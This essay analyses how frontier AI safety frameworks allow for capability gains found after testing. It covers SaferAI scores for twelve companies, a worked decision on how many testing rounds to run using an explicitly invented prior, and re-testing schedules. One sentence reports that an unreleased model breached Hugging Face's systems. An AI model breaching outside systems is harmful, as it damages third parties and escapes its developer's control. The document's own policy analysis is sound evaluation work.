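Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that using or stealing the model will not make people much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer could make that argument with or without a headroom prior, and the policy's table of capability thresholds contains no numerical buffer. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

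OpenAI accepts the principle behind a buffer, but the policy statements below do not set its size. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's 2025 policy as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability. The company planned to combine cheap, frequent tests with rarer, more rigorous ones. In the same revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it was still developing elicitation techniques for several risks that it did not yet formally track.

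Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its safety policy again in August, after finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability and that another unreleased model had breached Hugging Face's systems.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by SaferAI, compares two versions of Google DeepMind's safety policy. In version 2.0, the company said it would update its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough to use) through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it said only that it "may" do so if monitoring after release made it necessary. This weakens the commitment that matters most for headroom, which is to reassess a model when people learn to get more out of it.

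The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Code also calls for a safety margin. Signatories could use the quantiles of a headroom prior to choose its size, as planners use Flyvbjerg's uplifts to set transport budgets. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a similar Californian law.

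California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, though SaferAI notes that it's unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to avoid numerical commitments, because it is easier to show that a company failed to provide a promised sixfold buffer than that it failed to provide a strong argument.

### How well frameworks count later gains

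SaferAI assessed the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, one of which covers how a company allows for post-training enhancements. To score well, the company should document how it includes them in its capability tests, or state a margin for enhancements that arrive after testing. It should justify the size of that margin with forecasts based on the speed of past enhancements, so the criterion comes close to requiring a headroom prior.

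Scores run from 0% to 100%. A score of 10% means the company barely acknowledges the issue, 25% means it addresses the issue partially with little detail, and 50% means it addresses the issue moderately but leaves important gaps. One researcher scored each framework first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The table lists the scores for this criterion and two related ones, with companies ordered by overall result.

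| Company | Allows for later enhancements (%) | Commits to regular re-testing (%) | Elicits as well as likely attackers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 0 | 90 |
| G42 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Meta | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| Microsoft | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Magic | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Naver | 0 | 90 | 0 |
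| Cohere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In SaferAI's ratings, no company scored above 50% on later enhancements, and half scored zero. Anthropic earned 50% for counting widely available enhancements when it judges a model's capabilities, and Microsoft earned 50% for re-testing at least every six months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. In explaining these scores, SaferAI does not credit either company with calculating a margin from past gains.

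The other two columns show that companies can explain how they test without committing to when, or the reverse. OpenAI described its elicitation methods better than anyone but did not commit to a testing schedule. Naver promised to test every three months, or whenever performance increased sixfold, but did not explain how its testers would match a real attacker's efforts.

SaferAI scored what companies wrote, and warns that their internal practice may be better or worse. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, not the 2026 version. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, although G42 scored zero on later enhancements. The criterion makes up less than 1% of the overall score, so a company could rank well while ignoring headroom.

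### A worked stopping decision

The invented prior can help testers decide whether to keep looking for hidden capability, as well as help them set buffers. It has a mean of 0.7 and a predictive spread of 0.52, measured in base-10 logarithms of training compute.

Suppose the danger level for a new model lies 1.5 units above its measured level, a factor of about 32. On the HumanEval curve, this is roughly the distance from a score of 20% to one of 60%. The distance from the mean, in units of the spread, is

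(1.5 − 0.7) / 0.52 ≈ 1.54

With twelve cases behind the prior, Student's t distribution gives a chance of about 8% that headroom reaches the danger level.

Let c be the cost of another round of testing, including any delay to the product. Let L be the expected loss that the company would avert by discovering the headroom. If the headroom is there, suppose a round finds it half the time. The round is worth paying for when

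0.08 × 0.5 × L > c, or L > 25c

L is much smaller than the worst possible harm, because most models that crossed the level unnoticed would cause no disaster. SaferAI quotes OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If an unnoticed crossing had a 0.03% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, L would be $60 million. If a round of testing costs $1 million, L is 60c, and the company should test.

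If that round finds nothing, the chance that the headroom reaches the danger level falls to

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.92) ≈ 4%

The next round is then worth running only if L exceeds about 50c. After a second failure, the chance is about 2% and L would have to exceed about 100c. If L is 60c, the company should run two rounds and stop. This assumes that every round is as good as the last. Testers usually try their best ideas first, so a third round by the same people would probably be worth even less than calculated.

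The answer depends heavily on the reference class. The table compares the twelve invented cases with METR's two results. Those results convert to gains of about 0.3 and 1.75 units if each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.2 to the log-odds, as on HumanEval. Both come from a single model, so their rows reuse the spread of 0.52.

| Reference class | Typical gain | Chance of reaching the danger level | First round pays when L exceeds | Rounds worth running at L = 60c |
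|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold work on a finished model (METR) | 2× | 2% | 100c | 0 |
| Twelve invented cases | 5× | 8% | 25c | 2 |
| The same twelve, four of them as lower bounds | 7× | 19% | 11c | 3 |
| Training of an unfinished model (METR) | 56× | 68% | 3c | 6 |

Depending on which row it uses, the company should therefore run anywhere from zero to six more rounds for the same model, costs and stakes. The second and third rows use the same twelve gains and differ only in whether four of them count as complete. Pre-registering the class would keep companies from picking the first row because they prefer its result, and the company should also publish how the decision would change under the other rows.

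The chance that a round finds the headroom is also a guess. If the testers would find it only one time in ten, the first round pays only when L exceeds 125c. Taken literally, this rewards a company for employing poor testers, since their work is rarely worth buying. But the 8% chance of dangerous headroom is the same whoever does the testing. A company with weak testers should hire better ones or tighten its safeguards without waiting for proof. At L = 60c, tightening them immediately would be worth up to

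0.08 × 60c = 4.8c

if the safeguards work. A safety buffer makes the same choice in advance, by paying for safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary.

The calculation also assumes that the company acts on what it finds. In SaferAI's assessment, eight of the twelve companies scored 25% or below for having a clear policy to halt development when safeguards are inadequate. If a company would act on only half of its alarming results, the threshold doubles from 25c to 50c. The company also has a conflict of interest, because it pays all of c while the public would bear most of L. A company that counted only a tenth of the loss would treat a loss of 60c as 6c and stop testing under every class in the table except the last.

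### Re-testing as methods improve

The calculation treats headroom as a fixed amount that testers either find now or never find, but people keep inventing new ways to use models. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, explains why one round of testing struggles to account for these later gains. To put an upper limit on what attackers could do, testers have to stand in for them. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. If outsiders publish a better scaffold, the contractors can read about it too. But no team can stand in for all machine learning researchers over all the years in which they might improve a model.

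Redwood Research suggests forecasting improvements and monitoring them. The developer would test the model under a conservative version of current conditions, then repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. This divides a long deployment into short periods during which conditions hardly change. Each test has to cover only the gains that could arrive before the next one, so the time t in the definition of headroom shrinks from years to months.

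The invented prior shows how much this can help. Suppose the typical gain grows evenly on the log scale, from zero at the time of the test to 0.7 units after a year, and the spread stays at 0.52. The chance of reaching the danger level is then about 2.5% after six months and 86% after three years. If gains instead flatten because people run out of ideas, like the attacker in the earlier example who draws ten new techniques a year from the same pool, the chance after three years is about 13%. A developer that re-tests every six months hardly needs to know which curve is right, because it will see the score rising.

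Re-testing suits models that stay on the developer's servers. If a new scaffold brings a hosted model close to the danger level, the developer can restrict access, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and go on improving it. Re-testing can still warn the public and may discourage the developer from publishing the next model, but the developer can't recall the first. The decision to release weights therefore has to rest on the three-year figure or a longer one, even though the record supports that part of the forecast poorly.

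Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can work on them as if the model had been released. If there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights soon after the test and can then work on them for three years, the 2.5% chance rises to between 3% and 7%, depending on the growth curve. A company with poor security should therefore use a larger buffer than its testing schedule alone would suggest.

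Frequent testing lowers the quality of each round. Anthropic originally tested every three months. In 2024, it finished one round three days late because its teams wanted more time to refine their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. With the evenly growing prior, the longer interval raises the chance of an unnoticed crossing from about 1.4% to 2.5%. Better elicitation could make up for that, but to know whether it does, Anthropic would have to measure how much the extra time raises scores.

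Elapsed time is also a crude guide to when a model needs another test. SaferAI gives full marks for a schedule based on both elapsed time and growth in training compute. Neither measure would have triggered a new test when reasoning training arrived in September 2024, unless one happened to be due. Developers could also re-test whenever a new method substantially raises scores on comparable models. The first check could be small, because a few dozen tasks would be enough to show a gain as large as the ones that matter here.
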